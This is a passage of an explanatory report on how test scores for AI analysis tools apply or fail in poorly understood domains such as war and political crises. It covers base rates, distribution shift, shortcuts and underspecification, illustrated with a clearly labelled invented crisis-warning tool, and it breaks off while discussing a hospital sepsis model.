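# Testing and bounding AI analysis in domains whose rules and limits are poorly understood

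## What a test score says and where it stops applying

Analysts use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to read documents, classify images, estimate risks and forecast events. Before relying on such a system, an organisation normally tests it on cases whose correct answers are already known, counts the mistakes and reports the result as a score. That score is a fair guide to how the system will perform at work in a well-understood domain, where cases recur, the possible outcomes are known and the rules are stable. Wars and political crises are poorly understood domains, where the rules, the possible outcomes or the limits are unknown, disputed or changing. In these domains, a system can score well on past data and then fail in ways nobody foresaw. Most public discussion of the problem concerns military and intelligence analysis, but a health ministry facing a new disease has much the same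 difficulty.

### A test in an easy domain

Motor insurance is about as easy a domain as an AI system will meet. British insurers paid out £11.9 billion on 2.5 million motor claims in 2025 (Insurance Post, *UK motor insurance once again hits record claims payouts*, 2026), and most of those claims closely resemble thousands of others. Damage to vehicles took 63% of the money, according to the Association of British Insurers (ABI) in *£11.9 billion paid out in 2025 to support motorists*. Insurers also soon learn what a claim cost. In a 2009 report, Progressive, a large American car insurer, charted its vehicle-damage payments by the month because they settle so quickly, and its injury payments, which take longer, by the quarter.

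Suppose an insurer wants a model that reads the first report of an accident and predicts whether the repair will cost more than £3,000. The insurer has a file of old claims, each with its final bill. Its developers give most of these claims, the training data, to a learning algorithm, which adjusts the model until its predictions fit the bills. They set aside the rest, the test data, until they have finished the model. Then they run the model on the test data and compare each prediction with the bill, which serves as the ground truth, or correct answer. If the model gets 160 of 2,000 test claims wrong, its error rate is 8% and its accuracy is 92%.

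Whether 92% is a good score depends on the base rate, which is the share of cases with the outcome of interest. If one repair in ten costs more than £3,000, a clerk who writes "under £3,000" on every form without reading it scores 90%. A simple rule like this is called a baseline, and a system has to beat it to be worth using.

Developers keep two separate sets of claims because a model can memorise. The *Generalization* section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* describes two students who prepare for an exam using earlier years' papers. One memorises every past answer, scores 100% on a recycled paper and may freeze on a new one. The other has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns, and might get 90% on either. A recycled paper would rank the first student higher, even though the second may do better on new questions. Some models are flexible enough to fit even random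 labels, so a low error on the training data doesn't prove that the model has found a pattern. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt (2025) calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

The arithmetic behind the trick is short. Call the population of cases P, the system's answer to a case f(x), and the ground truth for that case y. The figure everyone wants is the true error rate R, the probability that f(x) differs from y when the case comes at random from P. Nobody can compute R, because nobody holds the whole population. The test error stands in for it:

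test error = (number of test cases where f(x) ≠ y) ÷ (number of test cases)

The developers fixed f before they looked at the test cases, so estimating R is the ordinary problem of estimating an average from a random sample, with each case like one respondent in an opinion poll. More cases narrow the margin of error, which statisticians express as a confidence interval. The training error can't be treated this way, because the developers fitted f to the same cases they would use to calculate it.

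Test data also become less reliable with reuse. A team that tries fifty models on them and keeps the best has begun to fit its choice to those particular cases, and the winning score will probably overstate how well that model performs on new ones. The usual remedy is a third set, the validation data, for choosing between models. In practice the separation is looser. The textbook acknowledges that the accuracies it reports are really validation accuracies, with no true test set behind them.

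### The population behind the score

That argument assumes that the test cases and the future cases are all drawn independently from the same population, P. If so, an error rate from 2,000 claims is good evidence about the next 100,000. Without that assumption, *Dive into Deep Learning* warns, we can't conclude anything about new cases unless we make a further assumption about how the old population relates to the new one. A test score therefore applies only to the population that supplied the sample, unless there is a reason to think another population is like it.

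Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it is used on. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. Models that had successfully predicted shopping trends, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A model trained to pick out flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work on towns in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks quite different.

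Motor insurance also changes over time. The ABI attributes high repair bills partly to the sensors, cameras and other costly components in today's cars, so a model fitted to bills from fifteen years ago would probably underestimate the cost of repairing a bumper now. Insurers can manage this because new bills come in within months, and developers can use them to find the model's errors and retrain it. Change does less harm in domains where corrections arrive quickly and in large numbers.

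For large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, the population is often harder to define. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on those questions from accuracy across the broader population of similar questions, and illustrates the difference with results from 22 LLMs on three benchmarks. Estimates for the broader population are more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of it. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not across the broader population.

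A test score applies, at most, to questions similar to those on the test. A set of chemistry problems is not a sample of questions about next year's coups, however carefully someone analyses the results. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026) says that test error is a reliable proxy for error in the population in supervised learning, where a model learns from cases with known answers. It describes the evaluation of generative models, which produce text or images of their own, as "still in the dark". An analyst who asks an LLM to assess a crisis faces both difficulties, because the output is open-ended and nobody has sampled the population of such questions.

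### The concern about war and politics

Military staffs would like help predicting events that have few past cases. Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) list crisis prediction and forecasts of political instability among the uses that government and industry have proposed for AI. They distinguish predictions based on physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land, from predictions about people, whose decisions follow no such laws and whose thoughts can't be observed directly. Even weather forecasts are reliable only a week or so ahead, although the physics is well understood and many instruments collect data. For uprisings, there are at most hundreds of past cases to learn from.

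In *Artificial Intelligence And War*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carol Kuntz (2025) argues that the US Department of Defense lacks the tools to predict how accurate its algorithms will be in war, which differs greatly from the few domains where AI has mostly proved itself. Individual programmes sometimes have excellent measures, but Kuntz sees no sign of department-wide measures that could inform decisions in the field or the command center.

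Kuntz is working from the public record, and classified efforts may look better. The worry persists, though. A mid-2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, criticised the department for going from one authorised frontier AI vendor to eight on its most highly classified networks without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. Models have improved a great deal since 2025 and may make better use of the history of uprisings, but this does not provide any more uprisings on which to test them.

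The problem also predates the current technology. Probasco and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that few military models of tactics or operations have ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. Staffs reasonably use them anyway, because an imperfect model can still help structure a decision or challenge an assumption. But saying that a model can help in these ways is a much weaker claim than saying it will be right 96% of the time, and a buyer should know which claim the seller is making.

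*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) attributes the gap to institutional conditions that benefit commercial AI but may be absent in war. In motor insurance, for example, standard forms, repair invoices and a legal duty to settle give each accident a consistent record with an agreed answer. No comparable institutions produce an agreed answer after a political crisis.

### An invented example: the crisis-warning tool

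The worked example throughout is an invented crisis-warning tool with invented figures. Each month, the tool predicts, yes or no, whether serious political violence will break out in each of 40 countries. Its developers test it on 2,400 country-months (one country in one month), which cover five years for all 40 countries. The correct answer is yes in 120 of these, but they belong to only 24 distinct crises because one crisis can account for several months. The tool catches 72 of the 120 and misses the other 48. It also raises 48 false alarms.

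| | Violence | No violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool answers yes | 72 | 48 | 120 |
| Tool answers no | 48 | 2,232 | 2,280 |
| Total | 120 | 2,280 | 2,400 |

The tool is right in 72 + 2,232 = 2,304 of 2,400 country-months, so its accuracy is 96%. The base rate of crises is 120 in 2,400, or 5%, so a baseline that always answers "no" is right 2,280 times. It scores 95%, only one percentage point below the tool, without ever warning of a crisis. A minister who hears only the 96% figure will probably think, mistakenly, that the tool seldom misses a crisis.

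Accuracy is a poor measure here because quiet months far outnumber the others. Recall is the share of real positives that the tool catches, which is 72 of 120, or 60%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, which is also 72 of 120. The two figures are equal only because there are 48 misses and 48 false alarms. The always-"no" baseline has a recall of zero, and its precision is undefined because it raises no alarms.

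These figures reflect the tool's skill better than its one-point lead in accuracy. Placing 120 alarms at random would catch about six positive months, while the tool caught 72. Accuracy can also rank a more useful system below a less useful one. A tool that caught all 120 positive months but raised 130 false alarms would score 94.6%, which is below the baseline. Many foreign ministries would still prefer that tool to no alarms at all.

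Recall and precision don't measure how the catches are spread across crises. The average crisis in the test lasts five months, so the 72 months caught could be roughly 15 crises caught from beginning to end and nine missed altogether, or three months caught in each of the 24 crises. The difference matters a lot to a ministry that wants time to evacuate its staff. The 120 positive months are also not 120 separate pieces of evidence, because the months of one crisis resemble each other.

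The test covered only 40 countries over five years. The 60% may also hold for another country, or for the same 40 after a war has changed their alliances, but the 2,400 country-months don't show whether it would.

To find out what a test score shows and where it stops applying, a tester first has to judge how well anyone understands the domain. The tester then learns why systems with good scores fail in new domains and how current models cope when nobody states the rules, and writes down the conditions of use and the exact claim. Next, the tester runs tests that go beyond the familiar data, decides how to score answers that arrive late or never, and bounds the error rate. Finally, the tester finds a way to detect unfamiliar cases, so that the tool can withhold an answer, and runs trials with analysts before anyone decides whether to use it.

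## Judging how well the domain is understood

A tester starts with the domain, because it limits what any test of the system can establish. Economists, statisticians and psychologists have long studied when the past is a guide to the future, and their work suggests six questions:

- Do cases repeat?
- Does feedback come soon, and is it clear?
- Are the rules stable?
- Is the list of possible outcomes complete?
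- Do the people concerned react to being predicted?
- Has anyone selected, hidden or falsified the data?

### Where the questions come from

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. A gambler can work out the chance of throwing a six without rolling the die. An insurer can't deduce the chance of a fire, but can count fires among many similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because too few past decisions resemble this one, and has to rely on an estimate. Knight called the first two cases "risk", because the probability can be measured, and the third "uncertainty". He thought uncertainty generally arises because nobody can form a group of similar cases.

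The difference is one of degree, which gives a tester room to cheat. As Knight noted, no case is wholly unique, so a tester can always form a group by defining similarity loosely enough. A tester with too few wars to study can add coups, border skirmishes and riots until the sample looks large enough, but each addition makes it a worse guide to the next war. Knight also described a group made up of one person's judgments in many different situations. People rely on such track records when they trust a doctor or a general. A tester can compile one for an AI system too, although Knight expected people to assess this kind of ability within a fairly definite field.

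*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) focuses on feedback. Hogarth calls an environment "kind" when feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" when it is misleading, poor or missing. The paper retells the story of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was admired for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were clear. He made his diagnoses by feeling patients' tongues and carried the disease from one patient to the next on his hands, so every new case seemed to confirm his skill.

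The paper describes one setting in which people learn and another in which they use what they learned. If the settings differ only by random noise, the environment is still kind, though predictions may be poor. If they differ systematically, as in distribution shift, more data from the first setting may not help with the second.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts who make good decisions quickly. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only where the environment offers valid cues and the expert has had a proper chance to learn them, with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection before the blood test does. Intelligence analysts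 may get good feedback on short-term judgments but little on long-term ones, so the same analyst can be skilled at one and unskilled at the other, without their confidence reliably reflecting the difference.

These conditions describe human learning. Software uses weak cues better than people do because it applies them consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared statistical rules with human judges. The rules did better in 63 studies, the judges did better in eight, and the two did about equally well in 65. The rules were still often wrong. Both experts and models can therefore be expected to have limited accuracy in a poorly understood domain, but that is no reason to prefer an expert's hunch to a model.

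Kahneman and Klein also accept that building a useful algorithm requires the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and little chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete. The last condition concerns the stability of the rules. Change is harmful only when it can't be anticipated from past data. Hogarth and colleagues give seasonal cycles as an example of change that follows a known pattern, which people can learn from experience.

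The question about outcomes comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). In its best-known example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer or throw it away. A table of six entries covers every consequence, because there are three actions and two states of the egg, good or rotten. If the cook doesn't know whether one bad egg spoils an omelette, the table needs four states instead of two, but the cook can still complete it.

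Savage used the term "small world" for a problem that someone can lay out in advance like this. He thought it "utterly ridiculous" to plan a whole life in this way, and beyond human power to plan even a picnic. He could not offer a general rule for choosing where a small world should end. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that later economists have forgotten that the theory was restricted to small worlds and have applied it everywhere. In a large world, an event can occur whose implications nobody had worked out, as in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. It may then be sensible to think again from the start, but Savage's theory only adjusts the old probabilities. A forecasting model with five permitted answers has the same weakness, because it will divide 100% of the probability among those five even when a sixth outcome is about to happen.

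Reactions matter because people, unlike storms, can learn of a forecast and change what they do. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay expect that once AI becomes good at solving a problem, a capable adversary will try to change the problem. A reaction can also make a prediction come true. Hogarth and colleagues imagine an employer who gives excellent mentors to the applicants with the highest test scores, then takes those applicants' good performance as evidence that the test works.

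The same employer illustrates the question about data. It never hired applicants with low scores, so its file doesn't show how they would have done. That gap was unintentional, but in war people often try to mislead. Tom Stefanick, in Brookings' *Why the AI revolution hasn't swept the military*, contrasts social media users, who label their own photographs and give platforms the data for free, with military adversaries, who try to prevent data collection or supply false data.

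### Four domains compared

The table answers the six questions for motor claims and three harder domains, and adds a figure or finding on predictability for each.

| | Motor claims | Share returns | Life outcomes | Armed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases repeat? | Yes, in millions | Yes, thousands of shares each month | Yes, thousands of families | Few, and unlike each other |
| Feedback soon and clear? | Months for repairs, longer for injuries | Almost at once, and exact | Clear, but after years | Often late and disputed |
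| Rules stable? | Mostly; costs drift | No; patterns fade | They change slowly | No |
| Outcomes listed? | Yes, a sum of money | Yes, a percentage | Yes, for a fixed survey question | Only in broad categories |
| People react? | A little, through fraud | Strongly, by trading | Sometimes, if an agency acts | Yes, deliberately |
| Data sound? | Mostly | Good prices, but failed funds can vanish from records | Good, with some dropouts | Gaps and deception |
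| Predictability | Chance moves a total of 10,000 claims by about 1% | About 0.4% of monthly variation | About 20% of variation at best | Experts no better than newspaper readers at long-term forecasts |

An insurer can calculate the motor figure because it can predict roughly how many drivers will crash next month, even though it can't predict which ones. If it expects 10,000 claims in a year and they are independent of one another, the actual total will typically differ from that by about 100, the square root of 10,000. Knight used the term "consolidation" for grouping cases in this way, which removes much of the uncertainty that attaches to each one.

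The figures for shares and life outcomes are R² values, the share of the variation in outcomes that a model's predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 100%, and predictions only as good as a single constant guess score zero. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), Gu, Kelly and Xiu tested a range of methods for predicting the monthly returns of American shares, and their best neural networks reached about 0.4% on data not used in training.

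For life outcomes, the best evidence is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*. They gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 American families, covering each child from birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades and eviction. The best entries reached an R² of about 20% for grades and material hardship and about 5% for the other four outcomes. Although the teams had thousands of variables available, their best entries predicted only slightly better than a regression that used four.

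Conflict has no comparable single number. Kahneman and Klein rely on Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, in which highly educated specialists did no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Shorter-term questions are easier, and both people and AI systems now do well on many of them in forecasting contests.

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS), a Scandinavian research project, has run competitions that come closer to the work of a crisis-warning tool. In the first, 15 teams forecast changes in the number of deaths from conflict in Africa. The natural baseline is a forecast of no change, which is hard to beat because most places have few or no deaths from one month to the next. Vesco and colleagues (2022), in *United They Stand*, found that combining many of the entries worked best, and concluded that the field needed new measures to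 recognise real improvements. In a second competition, teams forecast a probability distribution over the number of deaths, which shows how likely a disaster is as well as the most likely outcome.

A tester can't simply add up the answers to the six questions, because one bad answer can outweigh several good ones. Financial markets are an example. Shares do at least as well as motor claims on the first two questions, and writers on AI often treat markets as an easy case because data are plentiful and every prediction is soon scored. But traders react to any pattern they can see, so the rules keep changing. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 published patterns and found that the returns from them were 58% lower after publication.

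A signal as weak as 0.4% can still make money. *The Hidden Structure of the Factor Zoo* (2026) reports a Sharpe ratio of 1.35 over 1987–2016 for portfolios based on Gu, Kelly and Xiu's neural networks. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above a safe asset's return, divided by the volatility, and 1.35 is high. The paper's newer model reached 1.50, but it used different predictors and a different set of shares, so the two figures are not a controlled comparison.

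A weak signal can be profitable if a trader uses it many times. A signal that is right 52% of the time is hardly better than a coin toss on a single bet. Over 10,000 independent bets of equal size, however, a trader can expect 5,200 wins, with a standard deviation of about 50, and the chance of losing more bets than they win is roughly 1 in 30,000. Real shares rise and fall together, so the actual risk of loss is higher, but a weak signal still gains value with repeated use. A government deciding whether to mobilise its army has only one bet, so a fund's profits are poor evidence that a similar model could guide that decision.

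Insurance also has a limit, because this calculation assumes that claims are independent. Suppose that weather, such as a harsh winter or a major hailstorm, can move every driver's risk up or down together, typically by 10% a year. An insurer expecting 10,000 claims would then face a typical variation of about 1,000, ten times the earlier figure. Expanding to a million claims wouldn't bring the variation below 10%, because the shared movement affects every driver. A new kind of catastrophe is harder still to insure, because the insurer has no past claims from which to estimate even the size of the shared movement.

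### Data and judgment in war

Goldfarb and Lindsay offer an economic explanation of why AI has done so well in business and why war is different. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Machine learning has made prediction cheap, which raises the value of good data and judgment, the things people use with it. By judgment, they mean deciding how much each possible result is worth. An online shop has records of millions of purchases and a clear goal, which is to sell more. In war, the data are sparse and unreliable, and allies, ministers and commanders may disagree about what they are trying to achieve.

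Lindsay's later article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, tests the argument against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell identified as favourable to machine learning. The conditions include well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of examples, clear feedback and a subject that changes slowly. Only one, a tolerance for error, looks fairly easy to meet in war, and even that isn't met in nuclear operations or a hostage rescue.

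The article also describes a 1980s dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project and argued that the software had to assume certain characteristics of enemy weapons, that the enemy could change some of them on the day of battle, and that realistic testing beforehand was impossible. Today's technology is quite different, but his objection still applies because it was about the enemy and the lack of tests.

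"War" is arguably too broad to judge as a single domain. Armies also order spare parts, schedule lorries and count ships in harbours, and these tasks have plenty of past cases and agreed answers. Stefanick, who is generally doubtful about military AI, says that it does well at finding patterns in images that satellites and other sensors collect in bulk. Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, had analysts label activity in a large sample of video, then trained a model to recognise similar activity in new footage.

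Goldfarb and Lindsay largely accept this, and sort tasks by the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgment. Logistics and administration have good data and clear aims, so they expect full automation of many such tasks. Strategy and command have neither, so people keep the advantage there. Intelligence and planning often have plenty of data but require difficult judgments, so analysts can use AI predictions if they work to guide and check them. A clear aim with poor data is the dangerous combination. A weapon with precise instructions about what to destroy but unreliable information about what is in front of it may fire on civilians or its own side.

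Kahneman and Klein class warfare with poker, as a highly uncertain activity in which good moves still reliably improve the odds. They rate the validity of long-term political forecasts as close to zero. A commander may therefore be skilled at placing artillery but have no skill at predicting whether the enemy's government will last three years.

The judgment must therefore be made task by task, and a well-understood task can become poorly understood. Recognising a tank is a well-understood problem until the enemy uses decoys, and planning supplies is routine until the depots come under attack. Goldfarb and Lindsay note that existing data may lose their relevance when the mission or the surroundings change, and that people have to notice when that happens.

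Their argument dates from 2020, when applied systems usually needed many labelled examples of their specific task. General-purpose language models have reduced that need and can give sensible answers about a crisis they were not specifically trained for. This weakens the case that scarce data will prevent military AI from working, but testers still have few past crises to test it on.

### The crisis-warning tool

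The tool's 2,400 country-months contain only 24 crises, so they provide much less repetition than their number suggests. If those crises include coups, civil wars and election riots, the developers have grouped them by the loose kind of similarity that Knight described, and there may be only a handful of each type. Five years is also a short period in which to judge whether the rules are stable. A tester would want to know whether any of the 40 countries changed its government, alliances or methods of repression in that time, and whether the tool did worse afterwards.

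Feedback comes fairly soon because each forecast covers a single month, though reports of violence from a closed country may be slow and disputed. The list of outcomes is formally complete, since every month is either a yes or a no, but only because the categories are crude. A riot that closes the airport for two days and a civil war can both count as a yes, though a ministry would respond to them quite differently.

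Once people use the tool, their reactions to its alarms will distort its record, and preventing violence can make it look worse. Suppose it performs exactly as it did in the test, with 120 alarms, of which 72 would be followed by violence if nobody acted. Diplomats act on the alarms and prevent violence in 18 of those 72 months. Only 54 of the 120 alarms now count as correct, so precision falls from 60% to 45%. Recall falls from 60% to 53%, because 102 violent months remain and the tool flagged 54 of them.

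The data may have a selection problem too. If the developers chose the 40 countries because their press reports violence reliably, the file leaves out the more secretive states, which are the ones a ministry most needs help with. If they included secretive states, some of the 2,280 months recorded as quiet may have had violence that went unreported. CSET warns that sensor placement, deception and social media can all skew data in this way. It adds that where combat data are scarce, traditional intelligence methods may be more useful than an AI system because they can draw on a richer understanding of the context.

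Judging the tool's two tasks separately changes the assessment most. One task is to predict whether an existing crisis will continue, and the other is to warn of a new one. A simple baseline repeats last month's answer. If each crisis is continuous and starts and ends within the five years, and last month's answer is known in time, this baseline misses the first month of each of the 24 crises and correctly predicts the other 96 violent months. It also raises 24 false alarms, one in the month after each crisis ends. Its recall and precision are both 80% and its accuracy is 98%, so it beats the tool on all three measures.

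Yet it never predicts a new crisis. Continuation is the better-understood task, with 96 examples and a simple rule that does well. A ministry would want the tool to predict onset, which is poorly understood and has only 24 examples. The tester should therefore ask the developers how many of those 24 first months were among the 72 months the tool caught.

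## Why a system that tested well fails in a new domain

A system that tested well can fail later because the new cases differ from the old ones, because it learned the wrong thing from the old ones, or because an opponent is trying to make it fail. Several of these causes often act together, but a tester still has to tell them apart because they leave different signs and need different repairs.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

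Let x be the input, such as a month's news reports about one country, and y the correct answer, such as whether serious violence broke out. The joint distribution P(x,y) gives the probability of each combination of input and answer. It is the product of two factors:

P(x,y) = P(x)P(y|x)

P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y|x) gives the probability of each answer for a given input.

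In a change of inputs, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, P(y|x), stays the same. Kuntz imagines an algorithm that has learned to find Russian camps from photographs of winter exercises, when the trees were bare. The invasion comes in spring, when the trees have leaves and the tanks are well camouflaged, so the photographs look different even though what counts as a tank hasn't changed.

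Even a new mix of familiar inputs can lower a system's accuracy. Suppose the crisis-warning tool gets 2% of country-months wrong where the press is free and 12% wrong where it isn't. If 80% of the test cases came from countries with a free press, the overall error rate was 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%, which matches the tool's 96% accuracy. In a group of countries with the opposite mix, the error rate would be 10%, even though neither the tool nor the causes of violence had changed. This shift is the easiest to notice, because a tester can compare new inputs with old ones before the correct answers are known.

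A change in base rates is clearer if we factor the same distribution the other way, as P(y)P(x|y). The frequency of each outcome, P(y), changes while P(x|y) stays the same, so crises become rarer or more common but look the same as before. The tool would still catch 60% of violent months and raise false alarms in 2.1% of quiet ones (48 of 2,280), but its other figures would change a lot, as the table shows for 2,400 country-months.

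| Base rate of violence | Alarms | Alarms that are correct | Tool's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64 | 22% | 97.5% | 99% |
| 5% (as in the test) | 120 | 60% | 96% | 95% |
| 20% | 328 | 88% | 90% | 80% |

When crises are rare, the tool's accuracy rises even though almost four in five of its alarms are false. A tester who watched only accuracy would think the tool had improved. The number of alarms is more informative, since it falls from 120 to 64. But a change in inputs can also alter the number of alarms, so the tester also needs an independent count of crises.

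Concept change is a change in P(y|x), which happens when the same input comes to mean something different. Kuntz's example is an enemy that starts moving soldiers in school buses. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) mentions a negative word that becomes slang for something good. For the crisis-warning tool, troops in the capital before an election might have meant a likely coup until a reform assigned the army to guard polling stations. The reports look the same as before, so comparing old and new inputs won't reveal the change. The increase in errors will show only when the tool's output is checked against new correct answers, which may arrive late in a poorly understood domain.

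A change in base rates also alters P(y|x), but a developer who knows the new rate can correct for it with arithmetic. After a concept change, the system has to learn the new relationship from new cases.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no lasting connection to it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on ink. Doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they thought were cancerous, so ink predicted cancer well. The ink would be missing in practice, because the classifier was supposed to help doctors make that judgment.

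*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) makes the definition exact by dividing the input into core and spurious features. For each answer, the distribution of core features is the same in training and in use, while the distribution of spurious features changes. An ordinary test comes from the same source as the training data, so it gives equal credit for using either kind.

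Removing the information that a system should need can reveal a shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) did this with the task of classifying the logical relationship between two sentences. The classifier scored 89.4% with both sentences. A version given only the second sentence scored 61.6%, when it should have done no better than chance (33.3%). The paper argues that 61.6% is therefore the proper baseline for this task.

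A tester could retrain the crisis-warning tool using only the number of articles about each country. If that version did nearly as well, the tool might mainly be measuring how interested journalists are in a country. It would then fail when a government expelled them. Large gaps in accuracy between groups of cases are another warning sign. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that shortcuts can leave accuracy unacceptably low for some subgroups even when average accuracy is high.

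### Underspecification

Often many different models fit the training data equally well, and the training process picks one more or less arbitrarily. It may pick one that relies on shortcuts even when others do not. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that score about the same on the ordinary test.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the average number of days that person stays infectious. Early in the outbreak, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, so early data reveal only this difference. Take two sets of values:

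- β = 0.3 and D = 10 give 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.
- β = 1.2 and D = 1 give 1.2 − 1 = 0.2.

Two sets of parameter values can produce the same early epidemic curve. But with one set, each infected person initially infects three others, and about 30% of the population is infected at the peak. With the other, each infects 1.2 others and the peak is about 1.5%. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, forecasts that fitted the early data identically had peaks orders of magnitude apart. The arbitrary starting value for D, the average duration of infection, determined which forecast the model produced. The data came from the same equations as the forecasts, so a wrong theory of epidemics didn't cause the difference.

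Larger models behave similarly. The team trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used during training. Their accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The spread was smaller for some other distortions, and only 0.3 points for changes in brightness. A model's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its score on distorted images. The team also trained ten models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on those from familiar cameras.

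Underspecification can make failure unpredictable without making it more frequent. Suppose every version of a system falls from 96% to 80% accuracy in a new region. A ministry can measure that drop once and plan for it. Now suppose half the versions score 95% there and half score 65%. The average is still 80%, so failures are no more frequent overall, but the ministry owns only one version and can't tell from its ordinary test score which kind it has. Measuring one version is also weak evidence of how the next will perform, so an update that leaves the ordinary score unchanged can still change how the system behaves in a crisis.

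A practical check is to retrain the system several times and see where the copies disagree. Pairs of D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers disagreed on about 25% of ordinary images and on 51% of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answers, which makes it attractive for political forecasting. Agreement is less informative than disagreement, because all the copies may have learned the same shortcut.

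### Missing outcomes and unrepresentative data

Some failures come from the list of answers a system can give. Kuntz describes a classifier with three labels, for tanks, military trucks and school buses, and says it also needs an "other" category because it will be shown other vehicles. Without one, it has to label an ambulance as one of the three. The crisis-warning tool can answer only "yes" or "no", so if a bloodless blockade emptied the capital of food, it would record a quiet month. A tester can look for this problem by asking analysts to describe a sample of cases in their own words, then counting how many fit none of the labels.

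A system trained on selective data can misestimate how common something is. In another of Kuntz's examples, experienced soldiers search the villages with the worst guerrilla problems first, and label many everyday objects there as suspicious. An algorithm trained on their labels then guides tired or inexperienced troops through a village with few guerrillas, where it flags far too many objects. The labels may all have been correct, but the villages were unrepresentative. Comparing the villages in the training data with the places where the troops will go would reveal this.

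Accuracy declines more gradually when the training data become outdated. Kuntz reports that some businesses replace their oldest training data at a set rate to keep their algorithms accurate. A tester can check for this decline by scoring the most recent cases separately. But one year of the crisis-warning tool's test contains only about five crises, so a drop from three caught to two could easily be due to chance.

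### Opponents who react

The changes described so far can happen without anyone intending them, but an adversary can also change a domain deliberately. In Kuntz's clearest example, an enemy programs its missiles always to feint to the right before they strike. American analysts see this in years of training flights, and their targeting algorithm learns to predict it. Just before the invasion, the enemy reprograms the missiles to feint left.

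Kuntz classes this as poisoned data, meaning data that an adversary manipulates to make an algorithm fail. It is also a concept change whose date the enemy chooses. If all 500 recorded flights went right, the algorithm would score 100% on any sample of them, and another 500 such flights would only strengthen the wrong conclusion. No calculation based on those flights could warn of the switch.

The tester therefore has to find out whether the opponent knows about the pattern, what it would gain by breaking it, and how hard that would be. Changing missile software is easy. Kuntz expects more from algorithms that combine several kinds of sensor data, because a vehicle with the shape, metal content and heat signature of a Russian tank probably is one. Disguising all three would take much more work than changing software. But the algorithm still may not help on a battlefield where both sides use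 Russian tanks.

People can also react to a system without trying to deceive it. If rebels learn that the crisis-warning tool reads their public messages, they may stop posting. A tester can compare the tool's results from before and after its use became public, although any change could have other causes.

### Two documented failures

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital software, used data from 405,000 patient encounters to develop a model that predicts sepsis, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without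 it, so guessing would achieve 0.5.

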